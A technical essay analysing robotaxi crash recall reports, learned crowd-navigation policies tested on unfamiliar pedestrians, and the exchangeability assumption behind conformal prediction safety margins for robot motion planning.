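On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the software at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software kept treating the hidden front section as moving forward, and forecast that the rear section would move forward with it. The car started braking too late.

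After the car could no longer detect the front half of the bus, it wrongly treated that half as still moving forward. The rear half was slowing in full view. Since it was reasonable to assume that the two halves move together, this should have been good evidence that the front half was slowing too.

Cruise described this as a prediction problem. But engineers usually call estimating a hidden object's current position tracking, so the fault is somewhere between tracking and forecasting. Cruise did not say whether the component responsible was learned.

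The fault entered the software with a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so it seems to have come from a change in the software rather than in how buses move. Cruise updated all its vehicles two days after the crash, but its filing does not describe what the update changed.

### Waymo in Phoenix, 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

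According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so the pickup stayed at an angle and never lined up behind the tow truck. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) said its software wrongly forecast the pickup's motion because of this "persistent orientation mismatch".

Waymo did not publish the forecast. The software may have assumed that a towed vehicle follows directly behind the vehicle towing it, which would have put the pickup back in the centre lane and out of the way. Nothing in either account suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup, but neither rules out an error in classification or tracking. Waymo did not identify any learned components.

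The second collision adds little evidence about how common the problem is. Both cars met the same pickup and presumably ran the same software, so they were likely to make the same mistake. Between 20 December and 12 January, Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles, again without describing the change.

### Zoox in Las Vegas, 2025

The crash that an official document most clearly attributes to a wrong forecast happened in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an empty robotaxi from Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, collided with a car. No one was injured. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how the software could fail when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan a path that relied on that prediction.

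According to a company statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep going. The statement describes the car as "quickly approaching", while the recall report describes cars that creep forward. It is more reasonable to forecast that a fast car will keep going than that a creeping one will.

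A false forecast of danger can cause a crash even though it makes a robot more cautious. Here, it led to an evasive manoeuvre that ended in a collision. It can also cause needless braking. Zoox reported that in April 2024 a test car wrongly anticipated a collision with a motorcycle approaching from behind and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into it.

Zoox found that the Las Vegas problem occurred only above 40 mph, probably because a faster car has less time to correct a bad forecast. The company kept its driverless cars off faster roads until it had updated the software, about a week later. It did not report which parts of the software were learned or how the update changed them.

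### Records that do not isolate the forecast

Other records don't establish whether the forecast or the response to it was at fault. On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco was turning left across oncoming traffic. Cruise's software predicted that an oncoming car would turn right into the robotaxi's path, according to IMPO's *Cruise Updates Software for Autonomous Vehicles After Wreck*. A backup system that Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) calls the "reflexive planner" then braked hard mid-turn, and the cars collided.

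The forecast had some basis. According to the police report, as quoted by Cruise, the other car was in a lane reserved for right turns and was travelling too fast. A predictor that relies on drivers obeying lane markings would also forecast a right turn.

NHTSA said the software could wrongly predict another vehicle's path "or be insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change of path, as quoted by Euronews (2022). A better predictor could fix the first fault, but the second might need a faster planner. Cruise stopped making such turns until it had installed an update that it said improved prediction.

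A more recent investigation provides even less information about forecasting. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars from the company Avride, some of which changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the lane-change problem to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which could result from a missed detection, a wrong forecast or a poor plan. Avride's remedy restricts lane changes and blocks them when the software identifies a possible conflict. This doesn't require a better predictor, but the software must still recognise the conflict.

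Counting every robotaxi recall as a forecasting failure would exaggerate the problem, because some recalls concern other faults. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes cars that could stop detecting a person lying right next to them. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs.

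A hidden person is also hard to forecast, because a predictor needs past positions. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had crossed quickly between two queuing vehicles, causing minor injuries. As of March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating, so it would be too early to blame the forecast.

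### Why the records give no failure rate

These cases are public because a crash occurred. A car that makes the same bad forecast on an empty road, or corrects it in time, usually leaves no public record. Even the federal reporting order covers only certain crashes, and Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presents NHTSA's analysis of them as descriptive statistics without safety claims.

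Cruise's 2022 filing, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), is unusual in giving enough data to estimate a failure rate. It reports one crash involving a wrong forecast in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Treating these turns as a random sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate of about 1 in 4.9 million turns to 1 in 22,000. This range is probably too high, because Cruise published the count only after a crash. It also doesn't measure how often forecasts were wrong without causing a crash.

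Reviewing all of a company's serious crashes avoids selecting only those that involve wrong forecasts. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, over probably more than 100 million miles of driving. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the 78 involved mistakes by other drivers. Wrong forecasts don't seem to be a leading cause of Waymo's serious crashes, but they could have contributed to a few of the rear-end collisions if the Waymo braked for a threat that never materialised, as the Zoox car did.

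A lack of repeat crashes after an update is also weak evidence that the update worked. Cruise's faulty software ran for ten weeks and caused one collision with a bus, so several weeks without another would have been likely even if the fault had not been fixed.

None of the recall reports for the Cruise bus crash, the towed pickup or the Las Vegas crash describes the training data, which is the largest gap for learned collision avoidance. The towed pickup seems to be the best example of an agent unlike the training data, because the towing arrangement was so odd, but Waymo may have had similar examples and a predictor that handled them badly. Its filing doesn't include enough information to tell.

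## Avoidance policies trained in simulated crowds

After a crash, investigators can sometimes compare a trajectory predictor's forecast with what happened. A pure avoidance policy produces no forecast, so they can infer what it has learned about pedestrians only from how the robot moves.

### How a policy learns to rely on yielding

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm never receives the rules that the simulated pedestrians follow. It receives what the robot observed, what the robot did, the reward, and what the robot observed next. Suppose that in situation s the robot takes action a, the pedestrians do b with probability μ(b | s), and physics then produces the next situation s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). The training samples reflect only the combination of the two:

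P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The samples therefore give the algorithm no way to tell a pedestrian's habit of stepping aside from a law of physics.

Suppose a robot and an ORCA pedestrian, each with a radius of 0.3 metres, will meet head-on in 1.5 seconds. To pass without touching, they need to be 0.6 metres apart sideways, so each moves aside at 0.2 metres per second. A robot that moved aside at 0.4 metres per second would also be safe, but it would reach its goal later, so training favours 0.2. If the same robot meets someone looking at a phone who doesn't move aside, the two are only 0.3 metres apart sideways after 1.5 seconds, and they collide.

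Halfway through, the robot could still correct its course by moving aside at 0.6 metres per second, which most robots can do. But if every simulated pedestrian has moved aside by that point, the policy has never been trained on someone still walking straight ahead, and its action there could be anything.

Including a few simulated pedestrians who don't yield would not necessarily stop the robot from relying on pedestrians to yield. In Li and colleagues' training set-up, a reward loses 1 percent of its value for each quarter-second step before the robot receives it. With ten seconds left to the goal, a one-second delay lowers the robot's total reward by about 0.26 points, and a collision lowers it by about 27. If the robot had to choose between waiting a second and counting on a pedestrian to yield, counting on the pedestrian would earn more reward on average as long as fewer than about 1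 in 100 pedestrians failed to yield. A separate penalty for unsafe behaviour would lower that threshold.

A simulator can avoid this problem by making the robot invisible to the pedestrians. The policy then has to avoid collisions without their help, which is safer, but it never trains with people who step aside for it. When it meets a real person who does, both might dodge to the same side, for example.

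The clearest evidence that policies pick up such habits comes from a cooking game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to share a small kitchen by playing with copies of themselves (self-play). In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually learned to expect movement in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. They often collided with people going the other way, and kept colliding until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues call their explanation of this behaviour speculative. But in their study with 60 people, agents trained with a model of human play scored significantly better overall than agents trained by self-play.

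Self-play can train agents that beat human experts at Go, but it can still fail at collision avoidance when other agents behave unlike those in training. In a competitive game like Go, an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent. Avoiding a collision is cooperative because neither side wants one, so both lose if one counts on a move that the other doesn't make.

### Three tests with unfamiliar crowds

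Li and colleagues provide the most direct measurements for robots in crowds. They tested three learned policies. CrowdNav++ receives forecasts of several steps for each pedestrian. GenSafeNav, from 2025, adds an estimate of how wrong those forecasts may be. Their own policy refines that estimate and is trained with more weight on rare, dangerous episodes. For comparison, they also tested two methods without learning, the social force model and ORCA.

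Each test had 20 pedestrians and ran 250 episodes for each of 5 random seeds. In crossing flow, pedestrians cut across the robot's route from both sides. In merging flow, they converged on a narrow area along the route and continued through it. In the third test, three quarters of the pedestrians sped up partway through the episode. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal, then the percentage that ended in a collision. In the remaining episodes, the robot ran out of time.

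| Method | Familiar crowd | Crossing flow | Merging flow | Changing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 11.7 / 21.3 | 1.8 / 16.8 | 3.7 / 20.0 | 28.9 / 42.4 |
| ORCA | 64.5 / 31.3 | 16.2 / 29.8 | 32.6 / 42.6 | 48.0 / 51.3 |
| CrowdNav++ | 87.6 / 12.4 | 60.6 / 39.4 | 62.2 / 35.1 | 53.9 / 45.8 |
| GenSafeNav | 97.3 / 2.7 | 70.6 / 26.8 | 77.4 / 19.9 | 69.8 / 30.1 |
| Li and colleagues' policy | 97.8 / 2.2 | 77.7 / 21.4 | 84.8 / 13.3 | 75.4 / 24.3 |

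GenSafeNav and the newer policy look almost perfect in crowds like those they were trained on, but both collide about 11 times as often when pedestrians change speed. The two policies differ by only half a percentage point in the familiar crowds, but by 5 to 7 points in the other tests.

These figures come from one simulator and one research group, which also built the best-performing policy. Li and colleagues ran the policy on a small wheeled robot without retraining it, but they present this in a video and report no success or collision rates.

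### Difficulty as an explanation

The crowds were harder to avoid as well as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity may not explain all of the policies' failures. In crossing flow, the pedestrians walk almost twice as fast as the robot's nominal top speed of 1.0 metre per second. A pedestrian who starts 3 metres from a stationary robot and walks towards it at 1.8 metres per second reaches it in about 1.3 seconds, which gives the robot time for 5 decisions. A pedestrian walking at 1.0 metre per second would take 2.4 seconds, which allows 9 decisions. Even a policy trained extensively with fast pedestrians would collide with them more often than with slow ones.

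ORCA's results support this explanation. ORCA has no training crowd, yet in crossing flow it lost 75 percent of its successes, compared with 31 percent for CrowdNav++, 27 percent for GenSafeNav and 21 percent for the newest policy. However, while the learned policies kept going and hit people, ORCA mostly got stuck. Its timeouts rose from 4 to 54 percent of episodes, and its collision rate barely changed.

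The changing-speed test allows a fairer comparison because ORCA and the learned policies almost never ran out of time in it. Collision rates rose by 20 percentage points for ORCA, 22 for Li and colleagues' policy, 27 for GenSafeNav and 33 for CrowdNav++. If ORCA's rise is a fair measure of the added difficulty, that difficulty could explain nearly all of the extra collisions for Li and colleagues' policy and about 60% of those for CrowdNav++.

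ORCA assumes that everyone else does their half of the avoiding. It collided in 31 percent of episodes even in the familiar crowd, possibly because the simulated pedestrians were not doing their half for the robot, although crowding could also be responsible. Li and colleagues do not report whether their pedestrians react to the robot. None of their three tests was designed to change how willingly people yield, so the results can't show whether reliance on yielding caused any of the collisions.

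A harder scene can lower a planner's success rate even when the planner has no learned avoidance policy. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues tested MPPI, a planner of this kind that simulates many possible paths and steers by a weighted average of them. When pedestrians crossed the robot's path, its success rate fell from 80 percent with 4 pedestrians to 10 percent with 12. Each setting had only 10 trials, so 10 percent means a single success, but a fall this large is unlikely to be chance.

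Even if difficulty explains most of the collisions, they still matter, because the test speeds are realistic. Murtagh, Mair and colleagues (2020), in *Outdoor Walking Speeds of Apparently Healthy Adults*, combined 35 studies and found that people averaged 1.31 metres per second at their usual pace and 1.72 when they walked fast. The speeds in crossing flow are therefore close to brisk walking. The training speeds, roughly 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, don't include the average usual pace, so the unfamiliar crowds represent real walking speeds better than the familiar one does.

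### An experiment to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity

The most useful missing experiment is to train a second copy of each policy in the new crowd. Call the familiar crowd A and the new one B, and write S(A, B) for the success rate of a policy trained in A and tested in B. The total loss then splits into two parts:

S(A, A) − S(A, B) = [S(A, A) − S(B, B)] + [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

The first bracket measures difficulty, the loss that remains even for a policy trained with the new crowd. The second measures unfamiliarity, the loss that such training would have prevented. CrowdNav++'s success rate fell from 87.6 to 60.6 percent in crossing flow. If a copy trained in crossing flow succeeded 80 percent of the time, about 8 of the 27 points lost would be due to difficulty and 19 to unfamiliarity. If it succeeded only 62 percent of the time, nearly all of the loss would be due to difficulty.

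Carroll and colleagues ran this kind of control in their cooking game. They tested agents with a simulated human as the partner, and trained a "gold standard" agent with that same simulated human. The gold standard agent scored lower with this partner than self-play agents did with copies of themselves, because the simulated human was a worse player. But it scored much higher than self-play agents did with the simulated human, so the partner's weaker play accounted for only part of the self-play agents' drop in score.

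The control depends on how well the second copy trains. If training in crossing flow gets stuck on a poor policy, the difficulty will look greater than it is. The researchers would need to give both copies the same network and the same amount of training, and preferably repeat the training several times.

An easier test to run would make both the pedestrians and the robot move 1.8 times as fast and have the robot make decisions 1.8 times as often. Every encounter would then have the same geometry and number of decisions as before. The task would be no harder, but the policy would observe speeds it had never trained on, so any extra collisions would be due to unfamiliarity. This works only in a simulator where the robot can change velocity instantly, because a real robot's acceleration limits would not scale to match.

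Statistical methods for analysing prediction errors are less suitable. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a model's loss of accuracy into three parts: hard cases from the training data becoming more common, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and cases rare or absent in training. The second part can be measured only on inputs that are common in both datasets. Pedestrian speed alone distinguishes crossing flow from the training crowd, so the two would share almost no cases and nearly all of the loss would fall in the third part. That part doesn't separate cases that are only new from those that are also hard. An avoidance policy further complicates the analysis because its actions affect which situations it meets.

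### Uncertainty in the safety cost

GenSafeNav and the newer policy are both designed to make the robot more careful when its forecasts are unreliable. They draw a prediction region around each pedestrian's forecast position, sized according to how wrong recent forecasts were. GenSafeNav uses circles, while Li and colleagues use ellipses stretched in the direction in which the forecasts have been missing most. If the predictor often misjudges how far people will walk but not which way, an ellipse can cover the likely positions while blocking less space on either side than a circle would.

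During training, the regions help determine a safety penalty that is separate from the reward. In Li and colleagues' version, the penalty at each step ranges from 0 to 3 points, and a collision gets 3. If the robot's edge is 5 centimetres from a pedestrian's, the penalty is 0.5. If the robot is also inside a region where someone may be in the next half second, the penalty rises to 1.5. The software then multiplies the penalty by a factor that grows with the uncertainty, and caps the result at 3.

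This cost is almost zero when the robot is more than 25 centimetres from everyone, even inside a prediction region. When a robot at 1.0 metre per second and a pedestrian at 1.8 approach head-on, the gap shrinks by 70 centimetres between decisions, so most of the cost comes too late for the robot to respond. The policy can still learn to turn earlier, because training also adjusts the actions that led to the cost. But the speeds in the training crowd determine how early it learns to turn.

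The algorithm maximises the reward minus λ times the safety cost, where λ sets how heavily safety counts. Engineers choose a budget for the cost, and λ rises during training when the cost exceeds it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update reacts to the accumulated excess, so the penalty responds late and the cost can swing above and below the budget. Their version also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, which reduces the swings. Li and colleagues use this version.

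None of this guarantees safety in a new crowd. The budget applies to costs in the training crowd, and λ is used only during training. In operation, the software keeps adjusting the prediction regions, but the policy's response to them stays fixed. The regions also missed more positions than intended in crossing and merging flow.

### What the tail-risk term adds

A policy can meet a budget on average cost despite rare disasters. Suppose that 95 of 100 episodes have a cost of 1 and the other 5 have a cost of 40. The average is just under 3, well within Li and colleagues' budget of 8, so λ would fall. They instead compare the budget with the conditional value at risk, which here is the average cost of the worst 5 percent of recent episodes. In this example it is 40, so λ would rise.

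The tail-risk term affects only λ. A higher λ increases the penalty for unsafe steps in every episode, not just the worst ones, so the policy may also become more cautious where it was already safe. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and Janson, 2015) derives algorithms that use the tail risk to adjust the policy as well as λ, which targets the dangerous episodes more directly.

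The measure also gives more weight to long periods of near-contact than to sudden collisions. If a collision ends an otherwise safe episode, the total is only about 3 points, which is within the budget. The separate 20-point reward penalty still discourages such collisions, but they don't raise λ by themselves.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of their policy that predicts circular regions, as GenSafeNav does, instead of ellipses, but keeps the new tail-risk training. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

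| Test | GenSafeNav | Circles, tail-risk training | Ellipses, tail-risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing flow | 26.8 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Merging flow | 19.9 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Changing speed | 30.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

The new training seems to account for most of the improvement in merging flow and changing speed, while the ellipses seem to account for most of it in crossing flow. The effect of the new training is less certain because the two training procedures may differ in more than the tail-risk term. A cleaner test would train the same policy twice, once with the average cost and once with the tail risk.

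The reduction in collisions came with some loss of comfort. The version with ellipses spent more of its time intruding on pedestrians' space than GenSafeNav did in all four crowds, and it stayed closer to them.

### More varied pedestrians in training

Training with pedestrians who differ in how much they yield is a more direct remedy for a policy's learned reliance on others yielding. Li and colleagues varied speed by about 20 percent either way and body radius by about 10 percent, but neither change trains a policy to handle someone who doesn't step aside.

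Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether training in varied surroundings is enough to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. In their simplest task, two agents score only if they both go to the same one of two locations. Agents trained by self-play with many locations coped well with new locations but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When the locations and the partner were both new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied locations and partners. If the same holds for crowds, training a robot in many streets would not stop it from relying on one style of yielding.

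Choosing the pedestrians is harder, because random variation may rarely produce the encounters that matter. Pedestrians designed to cause as many collisions as possible may just charge at the robot, which teaches it little. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, addressed both problems in simulated mazes. They trained a second agent alongside the main one and rewarded a maze generator for producing mazes that the second agent could solve and the main agent could not. Impossible mazes earned no reward because both agents failed. The same method could generate pedestrians who are difficult but possible to avoid, though the mazes contained no moving crowds.

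Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Removing this part of the training lowered scores with unfamiliar partners. They could also predict an AI partner's next move from the agent's internal state far better than chance. If a crowd-navigation policy were trained this way, engineers could compare its predictions with what pedestrians do. They could then discover that the policy predicts every pedestrian will step aside, before it meets one who doesn't.

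## The conformal safety guarantee and exchangeability

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a robot's safety margin so that it is large enough with a stated probability, such as 90 percent. It works with any predictor, however inaccurate, and with any pattern of human movement. It mainly requires that the people the robot meets be statistically interchangeable with those whose movements engineers used to measure the errors.

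### How the method sets a radius

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, divides the recordings in two. Engineers train the predictor on one part and keep the other, the calibration data, for measuring its errors. To put a margin around a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, they do the following:

1. They run the finished predictor on K calibration cases and compute a nonconformity score for each. Here the score is the distance in metres between the forecast position and the true one.
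2. They sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
3. They choose an acceptable failure probability α and compute the rank m = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. They take the m-th smallest score as the radius C. If m is larger than K, the radius is infinite.

In operation, the robot draws a circle of radius C around each new forecast. This circle is the prediction region, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the other agent's true position.

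With 99 calibration cases and a failure probability of 10 percent, m is 90, so C is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. At 1 percent, C is the largest score. At 0.5 percent, m is 100 and the radius is infinite, because 99 cases contain too little information about such rare errors.

### Why the radius is large enough

To prove the guarantee, we pool the new pedestrian's score with the K calibration scores and assume that no two of the K + 1 scores are equal.

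1. Assume that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.
2. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. It holds each rank from 1 to K + 1 with probability 1/(K + 1).
3. If the new score has rank r, exactly r − 1 calibration scores are below it. It is therefore no larger than C exactly when r ≤ m.
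4. Coverage is the probability that r ≤ m, which is m/(K + 1). Since m is at least (K + 1)(1 − α), coverage is at least 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(K + 1) to the coverage probability, so the circle is barely larger than necessary. The proof does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. A worse predictor has larger scores, which produce a larger circle with the same coverage.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose rain slows everybody down one day, and the calibration cases and the new case all come from that day. Their scores rise or fall together, but each one is still equally likely to be the largest. This is no longer true if the new case comes from a dry day. Cutting one afternoon's recording into 1,500 short clips therefore produces many scores but little evidence about other afternoons.

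Distribution shift breaks step 2. Suppose runners make up 5 percent of the people in the calibration data but 30 percent of the people in the new place, and the predictor makes larger errors on runners. The new score is then more likely to rank high than low.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the exact probability that a particular case is the new one when we see all K + 1 cases without knowing which is new. This probability is proportional to how common such cases are in the new place, divided by how common they are in the calibration data. That ratio is 30/5 = 6 for a runner and 70/95, or about 0.74, for a walker, so any particular runner is about eight times as likely as any particular walker to be the new case. If engineers know these ratios, they can reweight the calibration scores to restore coverage, as Tibshirani, Barber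 and colleagues proposed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*.

If they don't know the ratios, the software still sorts the scores and returns the same radius it would without the shift, and nothing in the calculation signals a problem.

### Which data have to match

The calibration data must match what the robot meets in operation, but the training data need not match either. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tests this on five recorded pedestrian scenes. The researchers trained a predictor on four scenes, calibrated it on half of the fifth, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with each scene as the fifth. Coverage averaged 90.9 percent, against a target of 90.

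What the paper presents as robustness to distribution shift is robustness to a shift between the training and calibration data, which the proof allows. The calibration and test cases came from the same scene. So if a robot moved to a new city, engineers could keep the old predictor but would need local recordings to calibrate it.

The stated probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, as *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) makes explicit. A real robot has only one calibration set, which may happen to contain unusually predictable people. For K independent calibration cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from a single set varies with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(K + 2)). With a 90 percent target, that is 3 percentage points for 99 cases and 0.8 points for 1,500.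 A robot calibrated on 99 cases could easily have true coverage of 87 percent, even without distribution shift.

### From one forecast to a whole trip

Lindemann and colleagues use these radii to plan a trip that is safe with a stated probability. Their score for each time step is the largest error among all the pedestrians, so one radius works for everyone at once. The radius serves as the margin C in the planner's constraint, ‖p − ŷ‖ ≥ ε + C. If the pedestrian's true position y is within C of the forecast ŷ, then the robot's planned position p satisfies

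‖p − y‖ ≥ ‖p − ŷ‖ − ‖ŷ − y‖ ≥ (ε + C) − C = ε,

and the robot keeps its clearance.

The prediction regions have to be right at every step of a trip. Lindemann and colleagues divide the acceptable failure probability for the trip, δ, equally among its T steps, so each step may fail with probability at most δ/T. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities, so the trip fails with probability at most δ. This holds even if failures at different steps are related.

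Dividing δ by T makes the radius depend on very few calibration trajectories. The driving simulation used K = 1,500 calibration trajectories, T = 30 time steps and δ = 5 percent, so each step was allowed a failure probability of 1/600. The radius was therefore the score with rank ⌈1,501 × 599/600⌉ = 1,499, the second-largest of the 1,500 calibration scores. With fewer than 599 calibration trajectories, the radius would have been infinite.

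Such an extreme score varies a lot from one calibration set to another. If the trajectories are independent, there is about a 29 percent chance that a set of 1,500 yields a radius that fails more often than 1 time in 600. The guarantee still holds on average, because other sets yield radii larger than necessary. But an engineer who wants to be confident that a particular robot stays within that failure rate would need more recordings or a larger radius.

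Because the robot carries out only the first action of each plan, the guarantee for the trip depends on the T one-step-ahead regions. Regions further ahead influence the plan, but a miss in one of them doesn't break the guarantee if the robot corrects its course in time.

The proof also requires the optimiser to find a plan that satisfies the constraint at every step. If the circles block every path, no such plan exists and the guarantee no longer holds. This limits how much safety engineers can gain by enlarging the circles. In the driving simulation, planning the entire trip at the start was impossible because the regions for distant steps were too large.

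The safety guarantee requires that the calibration trajectories are drawn independently from the same distribution D as the trajectories in operation, and that the robot does not change D. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that robust prediction regions, which hold for every distribution close enough to D, could handle some shifts, but they do not test this.

### What the simulations tested

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. With ORCA pedestrians, they set T to 20 and δ to 5 percent and forecast all 20 steps from the start. Every pedestrian stayed inside the prediction regions at every step in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6 percent, well above the required 95 percent.

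The margin above the target is probably due to Boole's inequality, which is exact only if no trajectory fails at more than one step. A pedestrian who is far from the forecast at one step is usually still far from it at the next. Failures are therefore concentrated in a few trajectories, and adding the failure probabilities across steps counts those trajectories repeatedly. The extra caution means larger circles, which force longer detours.

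The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians at an intersection. The car violated its required clearance in 1 of 100 runs. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, only about 4 percent of tests of 100 runs would have one violation or none, so the true rate in this simulator is probably below 5 percent.

The CARLA result doesn't strictly confirm the theorem, because the researchers departed from it in three ways:

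- The trip had 60 steps, but they calculated the radii for 30. With a failure probability of 1/600 per step, Boole's inequality gives 10 percent for 60 steps, not 5.
- They found that the radii for a given number of steps ahead were similar throughout the trip, and used the smallest.
- They allowed the optimiser to violate the safety margin at a cost, since otherwise it sometimes might not have found a plan.

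All three changes make the car less cautious than the theorem requires, so the low failure rate shows that the method called for somewhat more caution than was needed in this setting.

The ORCA trajectories and the CARLA trajectories each came from a single simulator, so neither test shows whether the assumptions hold on a real street. The tests do add evidence, beyond the proof, that the regions are small enough for a planner to use.

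### Walkers and runners

A simple example shows how much a shift can matter. Suppose that 95 percent of the people in the calibration data are walkers and 5 percent are runners, and that the target is 90 percent coverage. Engineers compute one radius for everybody. Walkers are easy to forecast, so the circle contains 94 percent of them. It contains only 14 percent of runners. Overall coverage is

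0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%,

exactly as required.

Now the robot moves to a path beside a sports ground, where 30 percent of people are runners. Walkers and runners behave as before, and the predictor and radius are unchanged, but coverage falls to 0.70 × 94% + 0.30 × 14% = 70%. During a race, when everyone is running, coverage is 14 percent.

Even in the calibration data, 86 percent of the runners fell outside the circle. The guarantee still held because it applies only to average coverage. The move made these misses more common, but an engineer who checked only the overall coverage beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

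A coverage target gives small groups almost no protection. With a target of 1 − α, a group that makes up a share w of the population can have coverage as low as 1 − α/w if everyone else is always covered. A 90 percent target therefore guarantees coverage of only about 67 percent for a group that makes up 30 percent of people, and a group that makes up less than 10 percent could have no coverage. On many streets, children, wheelchair users and people on scooters could each be that small a group.

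Collisions are less frequent than forecast misses because many forecast errors are harmless or the robot corrects them in time. But the method no longer provides any assurance for the 86 percent of runners outside the circle, and the robot's safety around them depends on luck and replanning.

The same effect appears in real driving data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports tests on the nuScenes dataset of a predictor that assumes each vehicle will keep its current speed and heading. The researchers calibrated it on one group of vehicles and tested it on another. Split conformal prediction had a coverage target of 90 percent but covered only 66.9 percent of turning vehicles, whose paths the predictor gets wrong because it assumes a constant heading.

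The constant-speed predictor's 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other, so calibrating it in Boston and testing it in Singapore made almost no difference. Learned predictors did much worse when Feng and colleagues moved them between cities. The constant-speed predictor isn't trained on local driving, so its errors depend on how often vehicles turn or brake and not on which side of the road they use. Its stability is of limited use, however, because a circle with a radius of 24 metres would cover most of a junction.

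A shift can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* reports a test that used vehicles moving slower than 5 metres per second for calibration and faster ones for testing. Coverage rose to 99.8 percent, compared with 89.7 percent when calibration and test vehicles came from the same group. Fast vehicles tend to drive straight, which makes them easier to forecast. The paper concludes that coverage never falls below target under a shift in speed, but this test covered only the shift from slow to fast vehicles. A radius calibrated on fast vehicles would be smaller and would probably fail to cover many of the slow ones.

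It is therefore hard to know in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high in an unfamiliar crowd. Coverage that is too high is safer, but it slows the robot and makes it more likely to find no path.

### A separate radius for each group

Engineers can protect runners by calibrating for them separately. They sort the calibration cases into groups, compute a radius for each group from its own scores, and have the robot use the radius for the new person's group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least 1 − α within every group. In the example, runners would get a larger circle and at least 90 percent coverage. The move to the sports ground would not bring average coverage below 90 percent, because a change in the mixture of groups cannot pull the average below a target that every group meets.

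Calibrating a separate radius for each group has practical limits. The robot has to identify a person's group before it makes the forecast, using only what it can observe. It could recognise a runner from a few past positions, but not a pedestrian who is about to ignore a red light. Each group also needs enough data of its own. At a failure probability of 1/600 per step, a finite radius for runners would need at least 599 recorded runners, or about 12,000 recordings in total if 5 percent of people run.

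Finer groups make the data problem worse, and no amount of data can fully solve it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when observations vary continuously, as positions and speeds do, any method that guarantees 90 percent coverage for every exact observation and every possible distribution must return regions of infinite expected size, which are useless. This is because a person might behave very strangely after one exact sequence of positions, and a finite dataset will almost certainly not contain that sequence.

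Separate radii also don't help with people who belong to no group in the calibration data, or with runners who behave differently from the recorded ones. The method still relies on exchangeability within each group.

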